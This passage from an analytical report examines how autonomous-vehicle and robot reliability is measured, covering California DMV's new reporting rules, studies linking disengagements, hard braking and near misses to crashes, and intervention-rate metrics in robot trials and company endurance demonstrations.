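Companies have to use the most judgement in deciding what counts as a system failure. The full term, "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", covers malfunctions in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, and includes cases in which the automated driving is "degraded or inhibited".

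Suppose a test car's sensors and computers are all working, but the software wrongly predicts that a cyclist will stop. The safety driver brakes just in time. Under section 227.50, this was a disengagement because safe operation required the driver to take over. Under the new rule, the company has to report it only if the wrong prediction was a malfunction.

It arguably was, because the definition is open-ended and the permitted causes include software issues and the actions of other road users. But a company could reply that nothing broke and the software worked as designed. If companies take that view, the count will leave out some of the takeovers that prevented crashes, which are the ones most worth knowing about.

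| Event in a test car with a safety driver | Section 227.50 | System failure under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and the driver takes over | Reported | Reported |
| The driver brakes because working software has misjudged a cyclist | Reported | Depends on what the company calls a malfunction |
| The driver takes over early near a school, as a precaution | Depends on whether safety required it | Not reported unless the driver was responding to a malfunction |
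| The driver takes over to park for lunch | Not reported | Not reported |

The company must also decide why the driver acted, because a takeover counts only if it was a response to the failure. The California DMV wants the data to show "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices", but these can overlap. If a careful driver takes over because the car has started to drift, an observer could fairly call that both a conservative decision and a performance issue.

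The new rule has better safeguards. Companies must give the time and coordinates of each failure and choose its cause from a list, and the DMV can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event. These measures will help the DMV check the failures that companies report. They are less useful for finding failures that companies decide not to report, since the DMV would first have to learn about them from someone else.

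### Immobilizations

Counting vehicle immobilizations still requires judgement about what it took to get the car moving, even though a car stuck in traffic is visible to everyone. The earlier draft counted a stop that required "manual intervention", a phrase that might have included advice from a remote assistant. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) shows that the department replaced this phrase with a requirement that a human drive the car, at the scene or remotely. The final definition seems narrower, although the DMV called the change an expansion of what manual intervention meant.

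The definition also doesn't quite fit the reporting form. Companies have to state how the car left the lane, and one option is a command from a remote assistant, even though the definition excludes cars that need only advice to get moving again. Companies might therefore differ on whether to report such a stop.

Cars that stop outside a travel lane don't count either. This rewards companies for programming a car in trouble to pull over, which is usually safer than stopping in traffic. It may be the only case where companies can improve the count by making their cars better. But the count doesn't measure how often cars fail to finish a trip.

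The reports will include much more detail about each stop than the old ones did. Companies must report how many minutes it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks, or was one of several stuck within 50 metres of each other. Readers will be able to distinguish a two-minute stop on a quiet street from a half-hour stop in front of a fire station, although each counts as one stop in the total.

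### Hard braking and miles

Hard braking requires the least judgement to identify, because software can find the events automatically. An event must meet all three conditions. Braking at just over 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for half a second reduces speed by only about 2.5 metres per second, so the car must brake a little harder or longer to reach the required 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles per hour.

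Companies had objected that an earlier threshold would include sensible manoeuvres and mislead the public. The California DMV accepted the objection and limited the reports to faster roads, where it considers unexpected braking more likely to cause a collision. It also dropped a requirement to explain each event's cause and the company's fix, since that would have meant reviewing every event by hand.

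The resulting number is more objective but comes with less explanation. Companies report the type of object the system perceived, which may not be what was there. If a car mistakes a plastic bag for a child and brakes, the report will list a vulnerable road user. The reports also leave out hard braking on 25-mile-per-hour residential streets, even when the car narrowly misses a child.

The count covers only braking by the automated system. If the system fails to brake and the safety driver brakes instead, that does not count as a braking event, and it may not count as a system failure either if the company decides that nothing malfunctioned. A company could also cut its count to zero by never letting the software brake harder than 4.9 metres per second squared, but its cars would then hit things they could have avoided.

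Miles travelled are the denominator for the other three measures. Counting them takes little judgement beyond knowing when the car is in automated mode, but companies still don't have to divide them by type of road. This creates a new problem for hard braking, because companies count the events only on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or more but count miles on all roads. A company that moves half of its driving on those faster roads to slower streets will roughly halve its braking rate.

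### Dangerous driving that none of the counts record

Since July 2026, police officers who see an automated car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, which gives the DMV a source of information that doesn't depend on the company's judgement. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 if the officer has marked it as a priority. The notices will presumably cover only a small share of violations, because an officer has to see each one.

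In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The rules reserve that term for conditions with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue while the department investigates. The decision followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

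A driverless car that goes through a construction zone without getting stuck or braking hard adds to the miles travelled but not to the counts of system failures, immobilizations or braking events. Where companies report those miles, the car's event rates will look slightly better.

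## Whether disengagements and near misses predict crashes

The California DMV dropped disengagement reports partly because companies argued that disengagements are only weakly connected to safety. Testing that argument requires crash data as well as disengagement data, and a clear definition of "predict", which could mean any of three things. Companies with few disengagements might have fewer crashes than their rivals, one company's crashes might fall as its own disengagements do, or a low disengagement rate with a safety driver on board might forecast few crashes once the driver is gone. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. A regulator deciding whether to let a car drive without a safety driver needs evidence for the third claim, which researchers have tested least.

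### One accident per 178 disengagements

Favarò, Eurich and Nader analyzed California's records from September 2014 to January 2017 and found one accident per 178 disengagements. This early figure is often repeated, and *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) still gives it as a general average.

Later writers have read the figure in two ways. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, say that one in every 178 disengagements led to a crash. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes an average of one accident per 178 disengagements, which could include accidents without a disengagement. These readings differ widely because Banerjee and colleagues found a disengagement in only 23% of crashes from 2014 to 2016. If the 178 figure covers all accidents, only about one disengagement in 770 came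 just before a crash.

On either reading, the ratio depends heavily on which companies are reporting. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) cites 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes from September 2014 to November 2018, or one crash per 1,289 disengagements. Two companies filed about 147,000 of the disengagement reports. Without their reports, but with all the crashes still counted, the ratio would be about one crash per 104 disengagements.

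Even a stable ratio wouldn't show that disengagements predict crashes. Song and colleagues cite earlier findings that total disengagements and total crashes both rise with total test mileage. Two totals that grow with mileage will rise together even if they are otherwise unrelated, so a fair comparison needs rates per mile.

### Comparing companies

Two papers from 2021 allow a rough comparison of disengagements and crashes. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles*, Hong, Min and colleagues counted disengagements at four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. Song and colleagues counted crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself until the collision or until a disengagement shortly before it.

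| Company | Disengagements per million miles | Crashes per million miles | Number of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 83 | 15 | 63 |
| Cruise | 120 | 67 | 95 |
| Pony AI | 225 | 10 | 2 |
| Zoox | 593 | 40 | 4 |

The rank correlation between disengagement rate and crash rate across the four companies is exactly zero. Pony AI, for example, had nearly three times Waymo's disengagement rate but a lower crash rate. This is weak evidence, since the periods differ and Pony AI's two crashes are compatible with any underlying rate from about 1 to 38 crashes per million miles.

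Only Waymo and Cruise had enough crashes for a firm comparison. Cruise disengaged about 1.5 times as often per mile as Waymo and crashed 4.4 times as often. But Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco and Waymo mainly in Santa Clara County, and the different streets might explain much of the gap in crashes.

### Following one company over time

Hong and colleagues also modelled how each company's disengagement rate changed over the two years, using a Poisson process whose rate can vary. The expected number of disengagements for one car on day t is λ(t) × x(t), where λ(t) is the company's rate per thousand miles and x(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles. Because the model separates rate from distance, it does not treat a drop in disengagements as an improvement if the cars simply drove less.

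Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles to 0.05, and Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05. Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, but the starting figure is uncertain because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little.

The paper treats a falling rate as a sign of growing reliability, and *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) still describes disengagement rates as representative of reliability. But Hong and colleagues did not include crashes in their model. Song and colleagues' totals, which allow only a crude check, show 73 crashes in 2.58 million miles in 2019, or 28 per million, the same rate as in the previous four years combined. So the overall crash rate was flat while disengagement rates at three of the four companies were falling.

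Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, similarly found that crashes per mile for cars with safety drivers in San Francisco rose very slightly between December 2019 and November 2022.

Both checks pool all the companies, which is a serious weakness. If Cruise drove a growing share of the miles, the overall rate could stay flat while every company improved. A proper test would compare one company's crash and disengagement rates year by year. Waymo had 63 crashes and Cruise had 95, which is probably enough data for that test, but neither paper includes it.

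### Takeovers just before a crash

Song and colleagues coded reports of 168 crashes as sequences of events, such as "the car slows, the driver takes over, another vehicle hits the car". In 92% of the crashes, another road user hit the automated car. A disengagement appears in 41 of the sequences, or 24%.

| Reason for the disengagement | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The safety driver took over as a precaution | 19 (46%) |
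| Another road user was behaving recklessly | 16 (39%) |
| The car made an unwanted movement | 3 (7%) |
| The disengagement was a planned part of the test | 2 (5%) |
| The safety driver made an error | 1 (2%) |

None of the 41 was traced to a fault in perception, hardware or software. That is a little hard to accept, because it isn't clear what besides the system would have caused the three unwanted movements. The explanations also come from the companies' own reports.

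Disengagements in general show almost the reverse pattern. Song and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Boggs, Arvin and Khattak that attributed 89% of the disengagements in its sample to system issues, such as errors in perception and planning. Most disengagements may therefore be quite different from those that precede crashes. Or companies may describe a takeover differently once a crash has followed it.

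The study drew all 41 disengagements from crash reports, so it left out every takeover that prevented a crash. In 28 of the 41 cases (68%), the collision came immediately after the takeover, with no other manoeuvre in between. Chen and Shladover cite this as a finding that 68% of disengagements happened when a collision would have been imminent without the takeover, but a sample made up only of crashes can't support that.

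To find out whether precautionary takeovers predict crashes, researchers would need to know how many happen without a crash. California's disengagement reports are too repetitive to give a reliable answer. Ward found only 312 different descriptions among the 6,584 entries for 2023. Khan and colleagues found that human drivers started 86% of disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports, some purely out of caution, but that only 4% of the reports had a distinct description.

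### Replaying a takeover in simulation

Crash counts leave out the crashes that safety drivers prevent by taking over. To estimate what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, developers replay the event in a simulator, a method called counterfactual simulation. Google used it on its early California tests and estimated that roughly one in five manual takeovers would otherwise have ended in contact.

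Google's car project later became Waymo, and Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how the company carried out the replays:

1. Engineers give the simulator the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover, along with its recorded sensor data. They run the same software version that the car was using.
2. They check whether the simulated car's path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user. If it doesn't, they count no contact.
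3. If the paths overlap, they replace that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would try to avoid a collision, and check again.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from the speed and angle of the impact.

The replay needs a model of other people because their recorded movements were responses to what the safety driver did. Suppose the software starts slowing for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never needs to brake. In the replay, the software stays in control and the automated car keeps slowing. Without the model, the recorded car behind would pass straight through it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

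Waymo applied the method to 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019. It also reported 65,000 miles driven without them from January 2019 to September 2020.

| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Injury possible, airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

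Two of the simulated contacts were real collisions that, according to the simulation, would have been worse without the takeover. One of the actual contacts involved a car with no safety driver. Cars with a safety driver on board had 19 real contacts, and the drivers prevented another 27, according to the simulation. By this estimate, the same cars would have had 46 contacts without safety drivers, about 2.4 times as many.

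Less than 0.1% of Waymo's disengagements led to simulated contact, compared with one in five of Google's. Most of the gap arises because the companies counted different events. Waymo counted every switch out of automated mode, including routine ones, while Google's figure covered only manual takeovers reported under California's narrower definition. Waymo's 27 contacts were less than 0.1% of its total, so its cars must have left automated mode more than 27,000 times, or at least once every 230 miles on average. Over roughly the same period, the company reported one disengagement every 12,000 miles in California.

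The number of simulated contacts also depends on how alert the simulated people are. Waymo calibrated its models on real collisions and near-collisions, but each model always responds the same way to a given situation, while real drivers vary. At 30 miles per hour, someone who reacts half a second later travels another 6.7 metres before responding, which could easily turn a near miss into a collision. In one case, the simulation assumed no reaction from a driver going the wrong way, whom Waymo presumed to be badly impaired or tired, and that driver's car hit the stationary Waymo vehicle at 29 miles per hour.

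Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive, and accept that future models may produce different outcomes. The models are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check them. A company could therefore game the measure by making the simulated people react faster, which would reduce its simulated contacts.

### When the safety driver leaves

A replay is in effect a forecast of how the car would do alone. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes comparing the estimated collision rates with those of human drivers to help decide whether the cars are ready.

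The 2020 data are too sparse to check that forecast. Forty-six contacts in 6.1 million miles is about 7.5 per million, so Waymo's 65,000 driverless miles should have produced about 0.5 contacts. They produced one, which is consistent with the estimate but also with rates several times higher or lower.

In the one comparison available, ordinary disengagement rates would have ranked Cruise and Waymo in the wrong order for crash rates. In the California reports for the year to November 2022, Cruise drove more than five times as far per disengagement as Waymo. But in Chen and Shladover's data for San Francisco up to August 2023, Cruise's driverless cars crashed about four times as often per mile as Waymo's.

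This comparison covers only two companies, which may have driven on different streets or at different hours. Chen and Shladover weren't testing disengagement rates, and they considered the driverless samples too small for firm conclusions. A proper test would need many companies, each with a disengagement rate from before it removed the driver and a crash rate on similar roads afterwards. California no longer requires companies to report disengagement rates.

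### Hard braking

Studies of hard braking, which California now collects data on instead, are much larger, but they concern roads. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared police-reported crashes with hard braking on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. The braking data came from cars using Android Auto, Google's in-car software. The regression controlled for traffic volume, road type, ramps and number of lanes.

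Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the association was much stronger in Virginia. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Assuming natural logarithms, a segment with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes per mile driven in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with this many segments, but the California effect seems too small to be of much practical use. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in traffic, infrastructure and driving habits may explain the gap.

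The study also doesn't test whether hard braking predicts later crashes, because the braking data are from September 2025 and the crashes happened over roughly the ten years before. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the finding to things that change slowly, such as the layout of a road. One of their examples is a short stretch of California freeway where even good drivers presumably brake hard, because traffic merges from another busy freeway while other drivers are trying to exit. Its hard-braking rate is more than 70 times the average for the state's freeways, and it had over 80 crashes in ten years.

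A smaller study, cited in *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026), also compared places. It found a strong correlation between hard braking and rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. The correlation was strongest for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line.

Neither study tested whether drivers or fleets that brake hard more often have more crashes on the same roads. Judging a robotaxi company by its braking would require knowing this.

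### Extrapolating from near misses

Time to collision is a more direct measure of a near miss. It is the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, so it reaches zero in a crash. A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 20 metres ahead has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

Extreme value models use near misses to estimate how often crashes happen. Suppose that in one month at a junction, 1,000 encounters come within 1 second of a crash, 100 within 0.8 seconds, 10 within 0.6 and 1 within 0.4. Each step of 0.2 seconds cuts the number tenfold. If the pattern continues, there will be 0.1 encounters a month within 0.2 seconds and 0.01 at zero, or one crash every 100 months. The estimate needs no crash records, but it depends on the pattern continuing beyond the closest near miss observed.

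In practice, the reduction at each step needn't be constant. Researchers usually pick a threshold of u seconds and fit a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the encounters below it. The chance that one of these encounters is a crash is then:

P(crash) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ measures how spread out the times are, and ξ sets the shape of the curve's tail. If ξ is negative, the curve has an end point, and if that point comes before zero, the model gives crashes a probability of zero.

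In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested the approach at five junctions in Leeds, England. They simulated five hours of human traffic at each, using a machine-learning model trained on recordings of real driving. When they fitted a curve to each hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% intervals for the junctions' actual crash rates. None of the predictions from an older traffic model based on fixed rules fell within those intervals.

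The score of five out of five is less impressive than it sounds. The junctions had only 17 crashes between them in three years, so the intervals are very wide. With hindsight, guessing 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five. Its average error would have been 0.65 crashes a year, barely worse than the model's 0.61.

The results also depended on how Liu and colleagues combined the data. When they pooled the five hours before fitting the curve, only three predictions fell within the intervals, although the average error dropped slightly, to 0.56. At one junction that had had two crashes, the pooled curve had u = 1.5, σ = 0.42 and ξ = −0.33, so it ended at about 0.23 seconds and implied that crashes couldn't happen.

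Like the braking studies, this study compares places. It also uses simulated human drivers, so it does not show whether a robotaxi fleet with fewer near misses will have fewer crashes.

Liu and colleagues also counted crashes in the simulation directly, with much worse results. At a junction with eight real crashes in three years, the simulated drivers crashed at a rate of 47,304 a year, even though their near misses had looked realistic. The training data probably contained very few crashes. Replayed takeovers should have smaller errors because they start from a real event and last only a few seconds, but they also depend on a simulator to determine whether a near miss becomes a collision.

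## Robot trials that count interventions per hour

A robotics laboratory can choose the task, the length of the run and what counts as help, while companies that test cars on public roads can't choose the traffic they meet. The laboratory's intervention counts are therefore often easier to interpret, but two laboratories can still get quite different figures from the same log.

### An hour at a conveyor belt

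*Habilis-β* (Tommoro Robotics, 2026) sets unusually explicit rules. Habilis-β is software that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Developers usually test such software one attempt at a time and tidy the scene before each attempt. Tommoro found that the performance of models that scored well on these tests could deteriorate quickly when they repeated a task, probably because every attempt leaves the objects in slightly different places and small errors build up.

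They therefore ran each model for a full hour. A humanoid robot had to take an item from each of two bins and drop both into a box moving along a conveyor belt, over and over. The operator recorded an intervention and reset the robot in two cases:

- Timeout: the robot had not finished the cycle within a time limit.
- Abort: the operator stopped the robot, for example with the emergency stop, because it could not recover without outside help.

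Tommoro reported each model's MTBI, calculated over the full hour, alongside its tasks per hour, because a robot can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. The rival models were Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. Tommoro trained each in two ways: on separate demonstrations of the task, and on a mixture of unstructured play and demonstrations that repeat the task without a break.

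| Model | Training data | Tasks per hour | MTBI | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Separate demonstrations | 19 | 46 seconds | 19.6% |
| π0.5 | Play and repeated cycles | 79 | 95 seconds | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Separate demonstrations | 33 | 54 seconds | 33.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Play and repeated cycles | 63 | 78 seconds | 57.7% |
| Habilis-β | Play and repeated cycles, sped up | 124 | 137 seconds | 82.7% |

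Tommoro emphasises the comparison with the π0.5 in the top row, which had about a third of Habilis-β's MTBI. The π0.5 trained on similar data is a fairer comparison, but it provides weaker evidence that Habilis-β is more reliable. That π0.5 needed about 38 interventions in an hour, and Habilis-β needed 26. Under the Poisson model, two equally reliable robots would differ by at least that much about 17% of the time. An hour was long enough to show that Habilis-β completes more tasks, but too short to show that it needs help less often.

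Every failed attempt counts as one intervention, so the last three columns are related. Habilis-β had 124 successes and 26 failures, a success rate of 82.7%. A faster robot makes more attempts per hour, so it has more chances to fail. When Tommoro sped up the training demonstrations in simulation, the success rate rose slightly, from 76.8% to 78.5%, and tasks per hour more than doubled, but the MTBI fell from 72 seconds to 39, meaning the robot needed help almost twice as often per hour.

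The time limit also sets a minimum MTBI. In the simulated tests, the limit was 15 seconds for two tasks and 30 for the third, so a robot that never moved would average 20 seconds. GR00T N1.5, trained on separate demonstrations, averaged 20.4 seconds and completed about one task an hour. Doubling the limits would double the motionless robot's MTBI, so a company that didn't publish its limits could easily inflate its results.

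Staff gave some help that did not count as an intervention. In the real-world runs, they shuffled the objects in the bins after five consecutive interventions and refilled nearly empty bins after three consecutive failures. The same rules applied to every model, but weaker models presumably benefited more. π0.5 failed four times out of five in its worse run, and Habilis-β only about once in six. Habilis-β's lead might have been larger without this help.

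### Seconds or metres

In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues sent four-legged robots to map trees in Finland, Switzerland and the UK. On each of the 16 missions, a safety operator followed the robot with a remote control and took over to prevent collisions or get it out of dead ends. The missions totalled 2.8 hours and 4.1 kilometres, with 67 interventions, or one every two and a half minutes.

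That count depends on how an intervention is defined. Safety operators reacted differently, so the team merged all commands within a 10-second window into one intervention. A longer window would have lowered the count and raised the MTBI.

The team also calculated MTBI differently from Tommoro, by averaging the lengths of the stretches when the robot walked by itself. On the first mission, the robot worked for 576 seconds with two interventions, which left three stretches averaging 176 seconds. Tommoro's formula would give 576 / 2 = 288 seconds. On the three missions without interventions, Mattamala and colleagues' MTBI is the length of the mission, while Tommoro's formula would require dividing by zero.

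They also reported the mean distance between interventions, which can rank trials differently from the mean time. On 4 May 2023, on one Finnish plot, the robot averaged 114 seconds and 39 metres between interventions. The next day, on another plot with the same equipment, it averaged 100 seconds and 51 metres. It walked faster on the second day, so it went farther between interventions even though they came more often.

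Distance is a poor denominator for a robot that gets stuck. The published averages imply that, in one mission that ended with the robot trapped in a bog, it drove itself for 81% of the distance but only 71% of the time.

Mattamala and colleagues summarize the whole project as autonomy over more than 80% of the distance, or 90% of the time. Pooling all the missions gives about 92% of the distance and 90% of the time. The 80% figure may be a minimum, since every mission exceeded it by distance. If so, most of the apparent gap comes from comparing a minimum with an overall share, rather than from measuring by distance instead of time.

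### One operator, four robots

*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one operator could supervise a team of robots prospecting on the Moon, using a Swiss quarry as a stand-in. Four robots worked for 40 minutes. Water damage had disabled a fifth earlier in the campaign.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time under unscheduled manual control, averaged over the four robots | 8.45% |
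| Autonomy ratio (one minus robot attention demand) | 86% |
| Share of the operator's time taken up by the robots | 78.2% |
| Share of time when robots weren't carrying out tasks (downtime) | 52% |

Averaging over the four robots understates how much of the mission the operator spent driving. The robots' shares of time under manual control add up to 34%, so the operator was driving one of them for about a third of the mission.

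The 86% autonomy ratio and the 52% downtime figure include some of the same minutes. A robot that is planning its next task counts as autonomous because nobody is helping it, and as down because it isn't carrying out a task. Some of the downtime was also mislabelled, because one robot, Husky, was doing useful work while its software recorded it as planning. Without Husky, downtime was just under 40%.

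Oberacker and colleagues describe the operator's workload as "only" 78.2%, but in earlier research operators did markedly worse above 70%. However, a quarter of the workload was troubleshooting, and the operator also had to mark targets that the broken robot would have found. A team with fewer faults might have needed much less attention.

With a large fleet, the choice of denominator matters even more. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that practised tasks such as packaging phones and shared what they learned. On average, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes, or once every 35 hours for each robot. Fault-related downtime was 1.3% of total robot time. None of these figures is an MTBI as Tommoro defines it, because they leave out the work of the people who reset the scene between attempts and labelled each attempt as a success or failure.

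### Endurance runs by companies

Companies have reported much longer runs, usually with less explicit rules. In April 2025 DYNA Robotics announced that its DYNA-1 software could work for more than 24 hours without human intervention, with a 99.4% success rate and 60% of human throughput, according to RoboticsTomorrow (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the evidence came from an internal test with a pair of robot arms. The arms had to take a napkin from a stack, fold it four times and put it in a bin. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) says they folded more than 850 napkins.

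These figures imply about five failures, none of which stopped the run. If each had counted as an intervention, as in Tommoro's protocol, the MTBI would have been about five hours. The comparison with people also needs explaining, because it implies a human speed that seems slow for four folds. The arms folded 850 napkins a day, or about 35 an hour, so a person working at full human speed would fold 59 an hour, or about one a minute.

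DYNA's work for customers may be better evidence than its 24-hour run. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment published by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that a DYNA robot at a commercial laundry folded over 200,000 towels in three months, with 99% accepted as good enough. Someone presumably had to find and refold the other 2,000 or so. DYNA's robots now run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries, according to heise, a German technology news site.

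Figure carried out the longest of the 2026 humanoid runs, livestreaming its robots as they sorted packages in May. The company planned to run them for eight hours but kept going. After 24 hours, its chief executive reported continuous operation "without failure" and more than 28,000 packages sorted, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026), citing the company's figures, reported that the run later passed 200 hours and about 249,560 packages, which works out to one package every 2.9 seconds.

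Outside experts who spoke to Business Insider noticed pauses and occasional errors, according to a summary by goargulaainews.web.app (2026). Figure therefore seems to use "failure" to mean a stoppage, not a mistake. At 99% accuracy, the robots could have mishandled about 2,500 packages without any such failure.

The 200 hours are also how long the sorting station ran, not how long any one robot worked. Three robots took part, and humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* mentions handoffs between them. Full-size humanoids typically run for two to four hours on a charge, according to the manufacturer UBTECH in TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026). If Figure's robots are typical and worked one at a time, the run needed at least 50 handoffs. Managing those without a person is a different achievement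 from one robot working for 200 hours.

AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, tested its robots on a wider range of work. On 2 and 3 November 2026, six of them staffed a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours (TechSpot, *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store*, 2026). They stocked shelves, made coffee and cleared rubbish while people put obstacles in their way and shook a container that one robot was trying to fill with food. They completed 1,730 tasks, or 12 per robot per hour, including 683 customer greetings. Two robots failed the assessment. One restocked too slowly, and the cleaning robot came to a full bin, left its route and ran out of the shop.

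| Run | Work | Speed | Reported result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA, 24 hours, 2025 | Folding napkins | 60% of human | 99.4% success, no interventions | Internal test |
| Figure, over 200 hours, May 2026 | Sorting packages | Near human, according to Figure | About 249,560 packages | Company headquarters, livestreamed |
| AgiBot, 24 hours, November 2026 | Varied shop work | No comparison with people | 1,730 tasks, four of six robots passed | Working shop, livestreamed |

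It is hard to tell from any of these results how much work people did. TechSpot points out that the account of AgiBot's shift doesn't specify whether the robots needed charging breaks, maintenance or human help. Someone must also have supplied DYNA's napkins and Figure's packages. Outsiders watching a livestream can spot errors at the sorting table, which they can't do with an internal test, but they can't see what happens off camera.

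### New objects and new places

A trial measures the intervention rate for one machine doing one job with particular objects in a particular place. The rate can be very different at another site. The forest robot needed help 37 times per hour in an English wood in June 2024 and 13 times per hour in a Swiss forest two weeks later. The team had chosen a Swiss plot with relatively little undergrowth and had also changed the software that controls the robot's legs. Much of the surrounding forest was too dense for the robot to enter, so neither rate applies there.

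Rivière and Denain call the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks "transfer", and consider the lack of it the main obstacle to wider use of robots. They assessed 14 kinds of work and found only two in full commercial use: picking varied items in warehouses and navigating underwater. Most demonstrations involved robots that developers had trained for one task in one setting. They advise assuming no transfer unless a demonstration explicitly shows it.

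Rivière and Denain reviewed an earlier one-hour demonstration in which Figure's robot sorted packages with a claimed 95% accuracy, about four times slower than a worker. They saw no test with other types or sizes of package. By May the company was reporting near-human speed. That is rapid progress, but 200 hours of sorting at Figure's own headquarters is no evidence of how the robot would perform in anyone else's warehouse.

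Laundry and tidying are the main exceptions. One of Physical Intelligence's models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not seen before. DYNA's robots have folded laundry in an office lobby, a parking lot and an exhibition hall. Success still varies by garment. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. If every failure needed a person, the robot would need help five times as often per garment on the harder items.

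The assessment dates from February 2026, and companies have since made broader claims. In April, Generalist announced 99% reliability for its GEN-1 model, and success at "production level" on a wide range of physical skills, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). Those results would answer much of Rivière and Denain's objection if they held up in buildings the developers hadn't prepared for, but showing that would take trials there.

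Trials of this length can establish even less about harm. MTBI counts a cleaning robot that runs into the street the same as one that drops a cup. Tommoro's logs distinguish aborts from timeouts, which helps, but an operator might abort a run to protect either a cardboard box or someone's hand. Measuring the injury rate directly would take far more operating hours. Even if nobody was hurt in Figure's 200 hours, the rule of three would only put the injury rate below one every 67 hours, and no warehouse would accept a rate near that.

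### Success, speed and human minutes

An intervention count is hard to interpret without the success rate and the speed. A robot with a 99% success rate would fail about once every three hours at DYNA's pace of 35 napkins an hour, but about once every five minutes at Figure's pace of about 1,250 packages an hour. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting intervention measures together with details of the system that decides when a robot should stop or ask for help, because the results are very sensitive to that system's threshold. A robot with a low threshold for asking for help may succeed more often but take up much more of people's time.

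The word "intervention" can also refer to different quantities. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than an earlier training method for robot arms, but it measures the share of the robot's steps that a person controlled. That share could fall because people intervened less often or because each intervention was shorter.

Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, measured the number of takeovers separately from the time they took. People corrected robots during tasks such as preparing breakfast and boxing up books, and the robots were retrained on those corrections over four rounds. Between the first round and the last, the number of takeovers per attempt fell by 63%, the share of time under human control by 70%, and the total takeover time per attempt by 72%. The robots' success rate without help rose from 26% to 94% over the whole process, so the fall in takeovers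 wasn't just a result of people choosing to intervene less.

Ai and colleagues also compared three operators correcting a robot as it hung up mugs. In the first round, two of them controlled the robot about 16% of the time and the third 35%. The operators presumably started with the same software, so a laboratory could probably have halved its intervention rate by choosing a different operator.

Takeover time leaves out the time people spend watching. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet measured the total and that their operators supervised throughout. In the forest, the robot walked by itself 90% of the time, but one person followed it with a remote control and another supervised the mission. Tommoro's operator apparently had to watch for the whole hour to decide when a cycle had timed out. That hour, spread over Habilis-β's 124 completed cycles, comes to 29 seconds of human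 attention for every two items packed, which may be longer than a person would take to pack them by hand.

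## Human-time task horizons applied to physical work

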